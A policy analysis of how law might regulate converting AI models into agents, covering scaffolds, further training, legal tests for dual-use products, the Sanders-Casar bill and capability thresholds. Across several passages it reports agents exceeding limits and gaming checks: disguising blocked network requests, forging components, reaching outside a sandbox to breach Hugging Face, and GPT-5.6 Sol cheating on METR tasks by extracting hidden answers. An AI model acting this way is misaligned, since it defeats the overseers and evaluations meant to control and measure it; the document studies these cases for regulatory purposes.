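The model still matters a great deal. In the official harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, Sol 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. Some news reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses. In the official harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol, and changing the harness added another 37 points to Astra's score.

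*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the software vendor Strands Agents, has since claimed an even larger improvement. It reports that the company's open-source scaffold raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. The vendor was reporting on its own product, so this is much weaker evidence than ARC Prize's tests. If the result holds up, an outsider can remove most of a model's handicap with free software and no help from the model's developer.

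ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third scaffold, which let it write and run code in a sandbox. Astra built its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards, for example, it wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. A model that can do this needs only a minimal scaffold from a person, because it can write the rest itself.

### Conversion by further training

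A base model needs more than a scaffold to become an agent, because it doesn't reliably follow instructions and makes too many small mistakes to finish a long job. Further training can fix both problems, and it can cost far less than making the base model.

DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that turning its V3 base model into the R1 reasoning model cost about $294,000, assuming that the computing power was rented at market rates. It had earlier put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million on the same assumption, so the conversion added about 5%. These figures cover computing for the final training runs, not salaries or earlier experiments, and a company without DeepSeek's expertise would have to spend more.

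DeepSeek trained R1, a reasoning model, mainly on problems in fields such as mathematics and programming rather than on long tasks with tools. Training a first-rate agent can cost much more, sometimes more than pre-training, as with Cursor's Composer 1.5. The cost of converting a base model into an agent therefore depends heavily on how good the agent needs to be.

Adding a scaffold to a model that already has this training costs almost nothing. The SWE-bench team says that anyone can repeat its GPT-5-mini run for $18, or less than four cents for each of the 500 problems. The test systems therefore need very different amounts of work to become agents. The reasoning model needs a short program and a command line, and the forecasting oracle needs code that acts on its answers. The base model may need training that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and people who know how to do it.

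### Public weights and access through a provider

Whether someone can convert a model into an agent also depends on how they access it. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Inkling have public weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run them in any scaffold and train them further. Users can also train a model to do tasks its developer taught it to refuse. The developer can't recall the copies or see what people do with them.

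A company that keeps its weights private and sells access over the internet has more control than one that publishes them. It can stop customers from retraining the model, limit how fast they use it, keep records and close accounts. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues divide responsibility among the developer of the model, the deployer who builds a system around it and the user who gives it a goal. In their example, an assistant asked to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake buys a plane ticket to Japan instead. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have refused to let it spend money. If the weights are public, one person can fill all three roles, and then perhaps only the company that rents out the computers can intervene.

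A provider has limited power to withhold tools. It can refuse to run code or browse the web on its own servers, but mini-swe-agent doesn't use those services. It finds the command in the model's ordinary text and runs it on the customer's computer, so the provider supplies only text. Withholding memory may be more effective, because OpenAI's models rely on hidden reasoning that the company can keep on its own servers. If OpenAI stopped preserving that reasoning between requests, many agents would get worse, though Astra still scored 62.7% under roughly those conditions.

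The provider can still monitor requests for signs of an agent, such as long series of commands and error messages, which most conversations don't contain. But a customer might avoid detection by spreading the requests over several accounts or presenting them as a programmer asking for help. Even a company that controls the whole system can notice too late, as OpenAI did with the attack on Hugging Face.

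Whoever runs the scaffold can impose stricter limits. In an early run with network access, Dan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting websites in 32 of 642 tasks, and in 25 of them it downloaded the project it was supposed to fix. They then blocked every connection except the one to the model itself. Gemini disguised a request for outside software as traffic to the model, but the request was still blocked. Some agents that couldn't download a component forged one instead, and a second check in a clean environment detected the forgeries. These measures worked because the researchers controlled the computers, so a provider selling text to a customer with a private scaffold could not have imposed them.

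### Banning only the scaffold or only the model

A ban on scaffolds alone would take products such as Claude Code and Codex off the market and stop law-abiding companies from running agents, which would prevent most legal use of agents at scale. But it would do little to stop someone willing to break the law. The essential program is so short that a competent programmer could write it in an afternoon or ask a chat assistant for it, and copies of mini-swe-agent are already widespread.

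The ban would also be hard to apply to people who do the scaffold's job by hand. A programmer can copy a command from a chat window into a command line and paste the result back. At 30 seconds a step, a job with 100 steps takes 50 minutes. If the law allowed this, the ban would mainly delay a single job, and add whatever protection comes from having a person read each command. Nobody could run 1,200 agents this way, so the ban would still make an operation like the one at OpenAI in July much harder to run legally. The ban would also prohibit some cautious designs, including Scientist AI with an audited scaffold that acts on its forecasts.

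A ban on models alone would target the part of an agent that is expensive to make and few companies can produce. Without a capable model, even an excellent scaffold does very little. But the ban would have to specify which models it covered. If it covered only models trained with RL on long tasks, a company could sell the base model and leave the rest of the training to its customers. If it also covered capable base models, it would remove every harmless product built on them.

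Neither version would recall weights that are already public, and a ban on agentic models would still allow a forecasting oracle that someone could turn into an agent with three lines of code. To prevent that, the law would have to cover combining parts into an agent, or prohibit some parts because they are so easy to combine.

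## Rules for things that could be used to build something banned

A legislature that wanted to stop people building agents might also try to ban the parts. Read literally, a ban on anything that "could be used to build an agent" would cover nearly every capable LLM, because a short program can turn one into an agent. It would also cover the Python programming language, the command line and most text editors. A workable rule needs a further test to identify the parts worth controlling.

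Lawmakers and courts have already had to decide how to treat things that could be used for something banned, including chemicals, gun parts, DVD software, video recorders and hacking tools. Their tests lead to different results for a base model with public weights and for a scaffold program such as mini-swe-agent. The result for the scaffold also depends on how broad the ban is. It would have almost no lawful use if all agents were illegal, but people could still use it to fix bugs with weaker models if the ban covered only the most capable agents.

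### Purpose and listed precursors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers some chemicals that factories use every day. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent in some inks and a precursor of mustard gas. Article II counts toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", provided the "types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A drum of thiodiglycol is therefore legal in an ink factory but not in a weapons programme, and a small printing firm with a warehouse full of it would have trouble claiming the exception.

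The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. A country may hold at most one tonne in total of the chemicals on the first list, which includes sarin, and it must declare any plant that handles more than a tonne of thiodiglycol a year. The lists determine who has to file reports and admit inspectors, but the ban also covers unlisted chemicals, such as chlorine, when an army uses them as weapons.

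A test based on purpose can cover too much. *Bond v. United States* (2014) concerned a woman who put toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover, burning the lover's thumb. Prosecutors charged her under the American statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The statute's wording covers almost any harmful use of a toxic chemical. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that, as the prosecutors read it, a parent who considered poisoning the goldfish with vinegar would possess a chemical weapon. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because it doubted that Congress had meant the statute to cover such a local crime.

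Under a similar test for AI, a base model would be legal for a university that studied it and illegal for a company that planned to train it into a prohibited agent. Once the weights were public, the developer could not know the purposes of everyone who downloaded them. The number of copies someone held would not indicate their purpose either, since one copy is enough to run any number of agents. The other things a developer owns might be better evidence of its purpose. A company with thousands of simulated year-long business tasks, and software to grade the results, has few reasons to keep them except to train a long-term planner.

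The scaffold would count as a precursor because it is used in the last stage of making an agent. Someone who used it only for permitted agents could claim the exception.

### Ready conversion

Whether American gun law covers an unfinished gun depends on how much work is needed to finish it. The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers finished guns and any weapon that "may readily be converted to expel a projectile by the action of an explosive". In 2022 the federal firearms agency issued a rule applying these words to parts kits that people were buying to make guns without serial numbers. Police sent about 1,600 of these "ghost guns" for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021.

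In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two. Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion discusses the "Buy Build Shoot" pistol kit. Someone who had never seen the kit made a working gun from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and instructions on YouTube. The Court did not say how long assembly could take before a kit would no longer count as a firearm. It held that the rule was valid for at least some kits and accepted that others might be too incomplete to count.

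Lower courts have had to be more specific about machine guns, because a related statute covers any weapon that "can be readily restored" to automatic fire. In 1973 an appeals court ruled that the statute covered a gun that needed about eight hours of work in a properly equipped machine shop. In 1980 another court excluded weapons that only a master gunsmith with $65,000 worth of equipment could restore. The 2022 rule lists factors including time, expertise, equipment, expense and the availability of missing parts.

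By these standards, the reasoning model without tools is readily convertible, because a programmer can connect it to a scaffold in minutes. A base model is closer to the weapons in the 1980 case. DeepSeek needed expert staff to turn V3 into R1, and it spent about as much on computing as the gunsmith's equipment would cost in today's money.

The scaffold is harder to classify. Anyone with access to a model can turn it into an agent almost at once, but it doesn't include the model, which is the expensive part, whereas the pistol kit came with all the main components. A court might reasonably treat the model as the thing being converted and the scaffold as the tool for converting it, like the drill used to finish a pistol frame.

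The effort needed to convert a model also changes over time. If other people publish better training methods and data, an amateur might be able to spend a weekend converting a base model that only an expert team could have converted at its release two years earlier. A legal model would then have become illegal without any change to its weights. A statute could avoid this by considering only the methods available at release, but it would then miss models that became easy to convert later.

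A test of this kind can also reach products nobody meant to ban. The challengers in *VanDerStok* warned that if an unfinished part counted as a finished one, the government could treat AR-15 rifles, which millions of Americans own, as unfinished machine guns. The Court answered that the government itself rejected this reading and that the two statutes differed. An AI law would raise the same problem for chat assistants, some of which may share weights with a capable coding agent.

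Most adults can still buy a kit for an ordinary gun that meets the test, but the seller needs a licence, the kit needs a serial number and the buyer has to pass a background check. A vague word such as "readily" is easier to accept in a law like this than in one that would ban the product.

### Primary design, other uses and marketing

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids Americans to supply tools for breaking the digital locks on films, music and software. A tool is illegal if it meets any one of three conditions:

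- it "is primarily designed or produced for the purpose of circumventing" a lock;
- it has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from that;
- the supplier markets it, or knowingly helps someone else market it, for that use.

In *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000), Judge Lewis Kaplan applied these conditions to DeCSS, a small program that unlocked films on DVDs. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted it on his website. The defence argued that its developers had only wanted to play DVDs on computers running Linux, which had no licensed player. Kaplan held that their motive made no difference, because the program's function was to get around the lock. An appeals court upheld his order against Corley in 2001. By then, two programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had written a program that did the same job in seven lines of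 code.

A base model doesn't meet the first two conditions, because its developer designed it to predict text and it has many commercial uses. Only its marketing could make it illegal, and the developer could avoid that by never mentioning agents in advertisements. The scaffold is more like DeCSS. Its function is to let a model act, so a ban on all agents would make it illegal whatever its developers intended. It would probably be legal under a ban on only the most capable agents, because it also works with weaker models.

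Inspectors could apply this test using design documents and advertisements, without running anything. But the history of DeCSS suggests that a law against such a short program would mostly affect companies and websites that want to obey it.

### Substantial lawful use and inducement

American courts have been more lenient towards suppliers whose customers infringe copyright. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued Sony over its Betamax home video recorder. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four because the machine was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording a programme to watch later. Sony did not have to show that most recordings were lawful.

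The Court limited this protection in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). Grokster and StreamCast gave away file-sharing software, and a statistician working for the studios estimated that nearly 90% of the files on one network were copyrighted. The Court held unanimously that lawful uses do not protect a company that distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright". It relied partly on the companies' efforts to attract former users of Napster, a music-sharing service that courts had already found to be infringing. It also considered their failure to develop filters and their advertising revenue, which grew as people used the software more.

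*Cox v. Sony* then made it harder to hold a supplier responsible. Record companies had won a $1 billion jury verdict against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers after repeated notices that they were infringing copyright. The Supreme Court ruled for Cox in March 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that a supplier is liable only if it intended the infringement, meaning that it encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it. Knowing about the infringement is not enough. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but thought the majority had needlessly ruled out other kinds of liability, such as aiding and abetting.

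A base model has more lawful uses than a video recorder, so it would easily pass the *Sony* test. A scaffold would pass too, unless the law banned every agent. *Grokster* would affect only a supplier that promoted the banned use, for example by advertising its weights as the quickest way to build an illegal planner. If Congress adopted the rule in *Cox*, a company that sold access to a model could keep serving a customer it knew was running a banned agent, as long as the company had not encouraged it.

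This leniency makes sense for copyright, where the usual harm is lost sales, which the infringer can pay for afterwards. It fits AI badly because the same general ability that gives a model many lawful uses could also make it dangerous as an agent, so the most capable base models would have the best defence.

### Tools for computer crime

Article 6 of the Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires member countries to criminalise supplying a program "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing" offences such as breaking into computers. The supplier must also intend someone to use it for such an offence. The article excludes tools for the "authorised testing or protection of a computer system". According to the convention's explanatory report, the drafters thought that a rule limited to programs made exclusively for crime would be too hard to enforce,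 while a rule covering every program that criminals might use would be too broad.

Germany's version of the offence alarmed security professionals, who test their clients' networks with the same programs that criminals use. Several people, including the head of a security company and a university lecturer, complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. The court dismissed their complaints in 2009, finding that the law did not threaten them. It explained that the law covers a program only if its developer made or modified it for use in crime, even if the program is especially suitable for that use.

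The word "adapted" would be useful in an AI law because it would cover someone who retrained a base model to break into servers, but not the base model's developer. It would also cover a scaffold that came with stolen passwords and instructions for attacking a bank, but not a plain loop that runs commands. The person who adapted the parts would be responsible, and the supplier would be responsible only if it shared that person's aim.

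But because the legal test requires intent, it deals poorly with accidents. OpenAI was running an authorised security test in July 2026 when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The exclusion for authorised testing would have covered the scaffold and tools it used, at least until the agents left the sandbox. A law about losing control of AI would need to cover people who built a dangerous agent without intending harm.

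### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The American bill to ban superintelligence would cover AI systems that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the banned abilities, according to the one-page summary that Sanders and Casar issued when they announced it.

It is unclear how much of this test remains in the bill Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September. Their press release that day, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, does not mention systems that someone could easily modify. It also changes "a broad range of domains" to "most domains" and "match or exceed" to "exceeds", so a system that only equalled people would no longer qualify. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the definition in the bill text much as the release does.

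The bill proposed by Casar and Sanders would cover systems well short of superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it would ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* adds the ability to evade shutdown commands and to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks, and says the bill would also ban owning or funding such systems.

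The bill's list resembles the list of precursors in the chemical weapons treaty, but it names abilities instead of ingredients. Some of these abilities are common. A chat assistant can deceive a person if a user asks it to bluff in a card game, and a coding agent can modify its own functions by editing the file that contains its scaffold. Unless the bill sets a minimum level for each ability, it would cover many products already on sale.

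The bill would also restrict systems that could help create superintelligence, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Read literally, this would cover coding agents, because they can write software for AI companies, and perhaps the scaffold.

The temporary pause deals with conversion more directly. As The Standard describes the House version, it applies to systems trained with more than a set amount of computing, and nobody could train, modify or fine-tune them until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model.) For a large base model, this would prohibit the reinforcement learning that makes it a good agent, and nobody would have to decide how easy the conversion was. It is less clear whether attaching a scaffold counts as modifying a system, since the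 scaffold lets the system act but leaves its weights unchanged. If it doesn't count, attaching a scaffold would fall outside the pause, because it involves no training.

If the final text includes "can easily be modified", regulators will have trouble applying it. A firearms examiner can find out whether a kit is readily convertible by building the gun and timing the work. An AI examiner who tried the same thing would be trying to build a superintelligence, which the bill prohibits. Regulators could instead estimate from smaller experiments how much a model would gain from more training, but this would be much less certain than a direct test.

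Any vagueness in the rules would matter because the penalties would be severe. Executives who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. According to The Standard, other people could be banned from the industry for ten years. Tom's Guide reports that the new department could order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

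The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. In September, Cappelletti wrote for the Associated Press that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The November elections improved its chances. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original supporters, wants her party to make it a priority from the first day.

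The present bills, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. President Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses, or 67 senators and about 290 representatives if everyone voted. Trump told the United Nations in September that "We will only encourage superintelligence", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Some who share the sponsors' worries also have doubts. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that the problem needed "a more measured approach".

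### Controls on the resources for building planners

The 2024 *Science* article by Michael Cohen and colleagues proposes both a ban on long-term planning agents (LTPAs) and strict controls on the resources for building them. Without such controls, a government might learn of an illegal agent only after somebody had switched it on. Computing hardware is an obvious candidate for control because advanced AI chips are expensive and few companies can make them.

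Cohen would exempt pure imitators of humans from the ban itself, so it matters a great deal whether a large pretrained model is also such a resource. It seems that it must be, because converting V3 cost DeepSeek much less than training it. Anyone with a copy of a base model's weights can in effect use the computing that went into training it. If a government controlled chips but not weights, they could therefore avoid a limit meant for companies that start from scratch.

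Governments could exempt a base model from the ban and still control who receives its weights, just as they license enriched uranium even though it is not itself a bomb. The controls would apply to pretrained models that save a builder most of the work of making a dangerous LTPA. They would not cover a small model that writes product descriptions, even if it were easy to put in a scaffold.

Strict controls on weights would end the publication of the largest base models, and they would come too late for models that are already public. Controls on hardware could still help with those, since retraining a large public model takes a lot of chips.

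Members of Congress have considered such controls. A bill from the 2023–24 Congress, published on GovInfo, proposed a review office to oversee frontier models, certain chips and cloud computing services. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would require a plan for continuous monitoring of hardware and cloud computing, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

The scaffold isn't worth listing as a controlled resource because it is too easy to replace. The simulated tasks and graders used to train an agent on long jobs are better candidates, because they take skill to make and have fewer other uses.

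### Licensing, reporting and duties on suppliers

A government that is worried about convertible models doesn't have to ban them. It could require a licence, demand reports or give suppliers duties towards the public. These measures differ mainly in when the government can intervene, and none of them works equally well for weights and for scaffolds:

| Measure | When the government can intervene | Base model with public weights | Scaffold program |
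|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Before anyone builds it | Stops new releases but leaves old copies | Removes it from shops, but people can rewrite it |
| Licensing | Before training or release | Allows refusal, but a later withdrawal does not recall copies | Costs far more to administer than the program costs to write |
| Reporting | Once a report arrives | Reveals the developer's plans but not what downloaders do | Produces a huge number of useless reports |
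| Duties on the supplier | While the supplier still serves the customer | Falls mainly on companies that rent out computers | Affects companies that run agents for customers |

The Sanders and Casar bill would apparently lead to licensing once its pause ended. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the new department, according to Stan. They would have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before deployment, Roll Call reports. Licensing lets officials consider a model's abilities, the developer's security and the intended customers together, so it needs a less exact definition of an agent than a criminal ban does. It also gives officials a great deal of discretion, and they may act slowly or favour large companies that can afford the paperwork.

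The Risk Evaluation Act is a milder version. It would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and let developers deploy an advanced system only if they met the programme's requirements. The copy of the bill on Congress.wiki, an unofficial website, sets a fine of at least $1 million per day of violation. LegisLetter notes that the bill counts releasing an open-source system as deployment. That is sensible, because once a model is published, no one can stop strangers from converting it into a banned system.

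Reporting burdens developers much less. Under an order that Trump signed in June 2026, frontier developers may choose to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov. Officials would then know about a dangerous model before its release, but they would need a separate power to stop it. American officials currently lack that power because the administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release, The Standard reports. Reporting works better under the chemical weapons treaty because inspectors can follow up on reports and a ban covers the worst cases.

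Duties on suppliers could resemble the European rules on ingredients for explosives. Since 2021, businesses that sell chemicals such as certain fertilisers have had to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. A company that rents out AI chips might have to verify its customers and report anyone who was retraining a large public model for no apparent reason. A company that sells access to a model might have to close the accounts of customers who ran banned agents. That duty would reverse the lenient rule in *Cox*, at least for AI. These duties are easy to justify because they barely affect lawful customers, but they depend on suppliers noticing suspicious activity, and OpenAI was slow to notice what its own agents were doing in July 2026.

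### Lawful use against irreversible harm

The main objection to all these controls is that nearly everything people do with a general-purpose model is lawful. They use it to translate letters, find bugs and summarise medical papers. If a legislature banned a model because somebody might convert it into an agent, millions of people would lose those benefits to stop a few. Many of the conversions are harmless too. For example, a company that puts an LLM in a scaffold to answer its email has built an agent. Governments usually deal with dual-use products by punishing the people who misuse them.

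Supporters of controls reply that punishment comes too late if conversion is cheap and the harm is irreversible. Suppose *N* people can afford to convert a model, and each has an independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe with the result. The probability of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If *p* is one in 100,000 and 10,000 people can afford the conversion, the result is about 9.5%. If only 100 people can afford it, the result is about 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the cost of conversion matters even when almost everyone is careful, since a lower cost increases *N*. No court can undo the catastrophe or recall the weights.

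The reply is convincing only if *p* is above zero, which depends on how capable the converted agent would be. A weak model in a scaffold is extremely easy to make but can't cause a catastrophe, no matter how many people make one. Ease of conversion therefore can't justify a ban by itself, and a law based only on it would mostly regulate harmless software. Guns are different because any working pistol can kill someone.

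A domestic ban might also fail to reduce *N*. If a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model, people who want to build a dangerous agent can download it, while law-abiding users lose the domestic version. According to Cappelletti, one of the main arguments against sweeping restrictions is that China would continue while America slowed down. The sponsors of the superintelligence bill accept that international agreements are necessary, and their bill would direct the government to seek them.

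The objection succeeds against a ban on every model that somebody could convert into an agent. It is much weaker against controls on the few models that would make a dangerous agent after modest further work, particularly if developers would need a licence only to publish the weights. A developer who was refused a licence could still offer the model as a chat assistant or rent it to supervised customers, so most lawful uses would remain possible. The refusal would mainly harm researchers and companies that need to run or alter the weights themselves, some of them seriously.

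A law along these lines could leave ordinary scaffolds alone and make it an offence to adapt or combine parts into a prohibited agent. Unlike article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the offence would have to cover recklessness as well as criminal intent, because the builders may mean no harm. The licensing scheme would still need a way to decide which models are capable enough to require a licence, preferably before their developers publish them.

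## Measurable thresholds and the stage at which a ban applies

To identify capable models before publication, a licensing authority could start with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Developers can estimate it in advance, and an inspector can check it against the chips used and how long they ran.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Osogami describes a common rule of thumb that estimates the total as 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Llama 3.1, a model from Meta with public weights, has 405 billion weights and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, so its total is

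6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25.

That is over the European figure but under 10^26, the level at which President Biden's 2023 executive order, since repealed, required companies to report their models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, also used 10^26. None of these rules was a ban, though SB 1047 would have required that, before training began, a developer be able to shut the model down completely.

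Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that his proposed ban could exempt systems below some amount of compute if regulators were confident that none of them could threaten humanity. He called compute a crude measure and didn't settle on a threshold, suggesting "10 to the 20 something" operations and then perhaps "10 to the 30 something". Above the threshold, the ban would apply only to long-term planners.

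The floor needs a second condition like this because compute does not measure agency. A forecasting oracle could take more compute to train than a coding agent, and a base model can have nearly the same total as the reasoning model built from it. Suppose a company publishes a base model that took 9.8 × 10^24 operations, and a customer's further training adds 5%, roughly the proportion DeepSeek added to turn V3 into R1. The total is then about 1.03 × 10^25, over the European figure. If the law counted only the customer's own share, 4.9 × 10^23, the new model would appear far below it.

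### Computing at run time

A floor is safe only if the systems below it really are weak, and Osogami's objection about computing at run time casts doubt on that. An agent might, for example, search through many possible plans before choosing one. Regulators could limit run-time computing too, but he gives several reasons why this would be difficult:

- Researchers know less about how ability grows with run-time computing than with training compute, and the relationship varies with the task and the model.
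- Several companies might run the same agent separately. Each could stay under the limit while the chance that one copy finds a dangerous shortcut goes up.
- An agent can store the results of one run and use them in another, so it is hard to say where a run begins and ends.
- An agent that keeps learning can train itself to do in one step what used to take a long search. Its run-time computing would fall while its ability stayed the same.

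These are good reasons not to treat a compute floor as a guarantee of safety. It may still be useful as a first filter, since a regulator with limited staff has to choose which models to examine first, and very small models are mostly harmless. But the regulator would have to lower the floor as training methods improve, which could make an existing model illegal, as a convertibility test could.

### A limit on task length

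A regulator could instead test what a finished model can do. METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this length is how long a person would need, not how long the model runs. A model with a 24-hour horizon might finish a 24-hour task in twenty minutes.

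Suppose a law banned every model with a time horizon above 24 hours. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, about two weeks before it took part in the break-in, and got three very different estimates depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Under a 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Legal |
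| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Banned |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Banned |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The 24-hour limit lies inside both intervals, so even if everyone agreed on a scoring rule, a court might not be able to tell whether Sol was above the limit. The second interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, because discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

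METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid programs in its intermediate submissions to find out what the final tests would check.

Neither of the simple scoring rules suits a ban. If cheating counts as failure, a model that cheats more gets a shorter horizon and becomes easier to sell, which is perverse in a law about losing control. This is a practical problem, because METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. If cheating counts as success, a model may get credit for being able to do a very long job when it only found the answer. A better rule would score cheating separately and let a regulator refuse a licence because of it, whatever the horizon. METR believes the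 prompts and the exact wording of the tasks also affect how often a model cheats, so the rule would have to specify those too.

OpenAI let METR test a version of Sol without its usual guardrails and see the model's raw reasoning. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A government testing models for a ban would need a legal right to the same access and to publish its findings.

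Although the figures were unusable, METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. A licensing board could reasonably act on such expert judgment, but it would be a weak basis for a prison sentence. METR also tested a finished model, which would be too late for a ban on building one. A developer would have to forecast the model's horizon before training began.

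### Permitting one more action at a time

Osogami, a researcher at IBM, wants to regulate how long an agent acts without human involvement. He assumes developers can exclude actions that are catastrophic by themselves, such as launching a nuclear weapon, and allow only ones that are normally harmless, such as searching the web. A few such actions in a row are probably harmless too, but nobody can be sure that a sequence of thousands or millions is harmless when an agent has chosen them to achieve a goal.

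His simplest rule raises the number of actions an agent may take before a person has to intervene by one at a time. If experience shows that every sequence of *T* − 1 actions has very low risk, then sequences of *T* actions have low risk, and the agent may take *T* actions. Once people have used sequences of *T* actions long enough to be confident that the risk is very low, the limit can rise to *T* + 1.

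The formal version applies to anything a regulator might want to compare, including training runs. Let *g*(z) measure how dangerous a sequence z is, with z acceptable if *g*(z) ≤ 0. Nobody knows *g*, but Osogami assumes that it changes gradually:

|g(z) − g(z′)| ≤ d(z, z′),

where *d* is the distance between two sequences. Now suppose z₀ is safe with a margin of ε, so that *g*(z₀) ≤ −ε. For any z within a distance of ε,

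g(z) ≤ g(z₀) + d(z, z₀) ≤ −ε + ε = 0,

so z is acceptable. A government would choose which sequences to treat as safe at the outset, how to measure distance and how large ε should be. In one of his examples, sequences of up to 1,000 actions are known to be safe, distance is the difference in length, and ε is 1, so the agent may take 1,001 actions. In another, the starting point is models trained with up to 10^24 operations and the limit is ten times higher, which produces the European figure of 10^25.

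### Whether the small steps add up

Each extension uses up the whole margin, because the argument starts from a sequence that is safe by ε and ends with one that may be only just acceptable. The argument is not a proof by induction, since before each further extension somebody has to collect new evidence that the longer sequences have a margin too. If that took one day for each additional action, raising a limit from 100 actions to 1,000 would take 900 days. Osogami wants the process to be slow, so he would not see this as an objection.

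It is harder to get evidence that an agent meets a threshold. If an agent completes 10,000 runs without a disaster, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Up to about 300 disasters in a million later runs would still be consistent with that evidence. That may be acceptable if the disaster is a lost parcel, but not if it is human extinction. The rule also assumes that later runs resemble the earlier ones, but Osogami himself mentions that an agent could behave harmlessly until a particular date.

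Measuring distance by length causes a more basic problem. Any two sequences of 1,000 actions have the same length, so the distance between them is zero. The assumption about gradual change then requires *g* to be equal for both, so reading 1,000 harmless files counts as exactly as dangerous as a break-in that takes 1,000 commands. Osogami says that length is not a direct measure of risk and mentions finer ways to compare sequences. But a measure that put break-ins far from file-reading would require a way to identify break-ins, which is most of the work a regulator wanted the rule to avoid.

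The assumption about single actions fails for the coding agent too. One of its commands can run a program of any length, so a rule that counts commands might count ten thousand operations as one. Osogami responds that an agent is not yet fit for deployment if its developers can't ensure that its individual actions are safe. Applied strictly, his proposal would ban any coding agent with an unrestricted command line, however low the agent's limit.

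Experience with longer runs supports Osogami's caution more than his method. OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model trained for long-running work and found new kinds of failure that its existing evaluations had missed. It paused access and wrote new tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that such a model's persistence gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. These failures don't refute Osogami's argument, because the earlier tests did not cover every shorter sequence, but no company is likely to have tests that cover them all.

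### Counting the actions of many agents

Limiting each agent's actions is not enough when agents work together, because one agent can take 900 actions and pass the job to another. Osogami proposes counting all their actions together. He represents the actions and their dependencies as an action graph and applies the same rule to its size, so a graph of *N* actions is acceptable if all graphs of *N* − 1 actions are known to be very safe. A central controller can keep the count. Agents without a controller would have to report their actions to each other.

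He admits he has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Each agent might have stayed under its own limit while the group took a vast number of actions.

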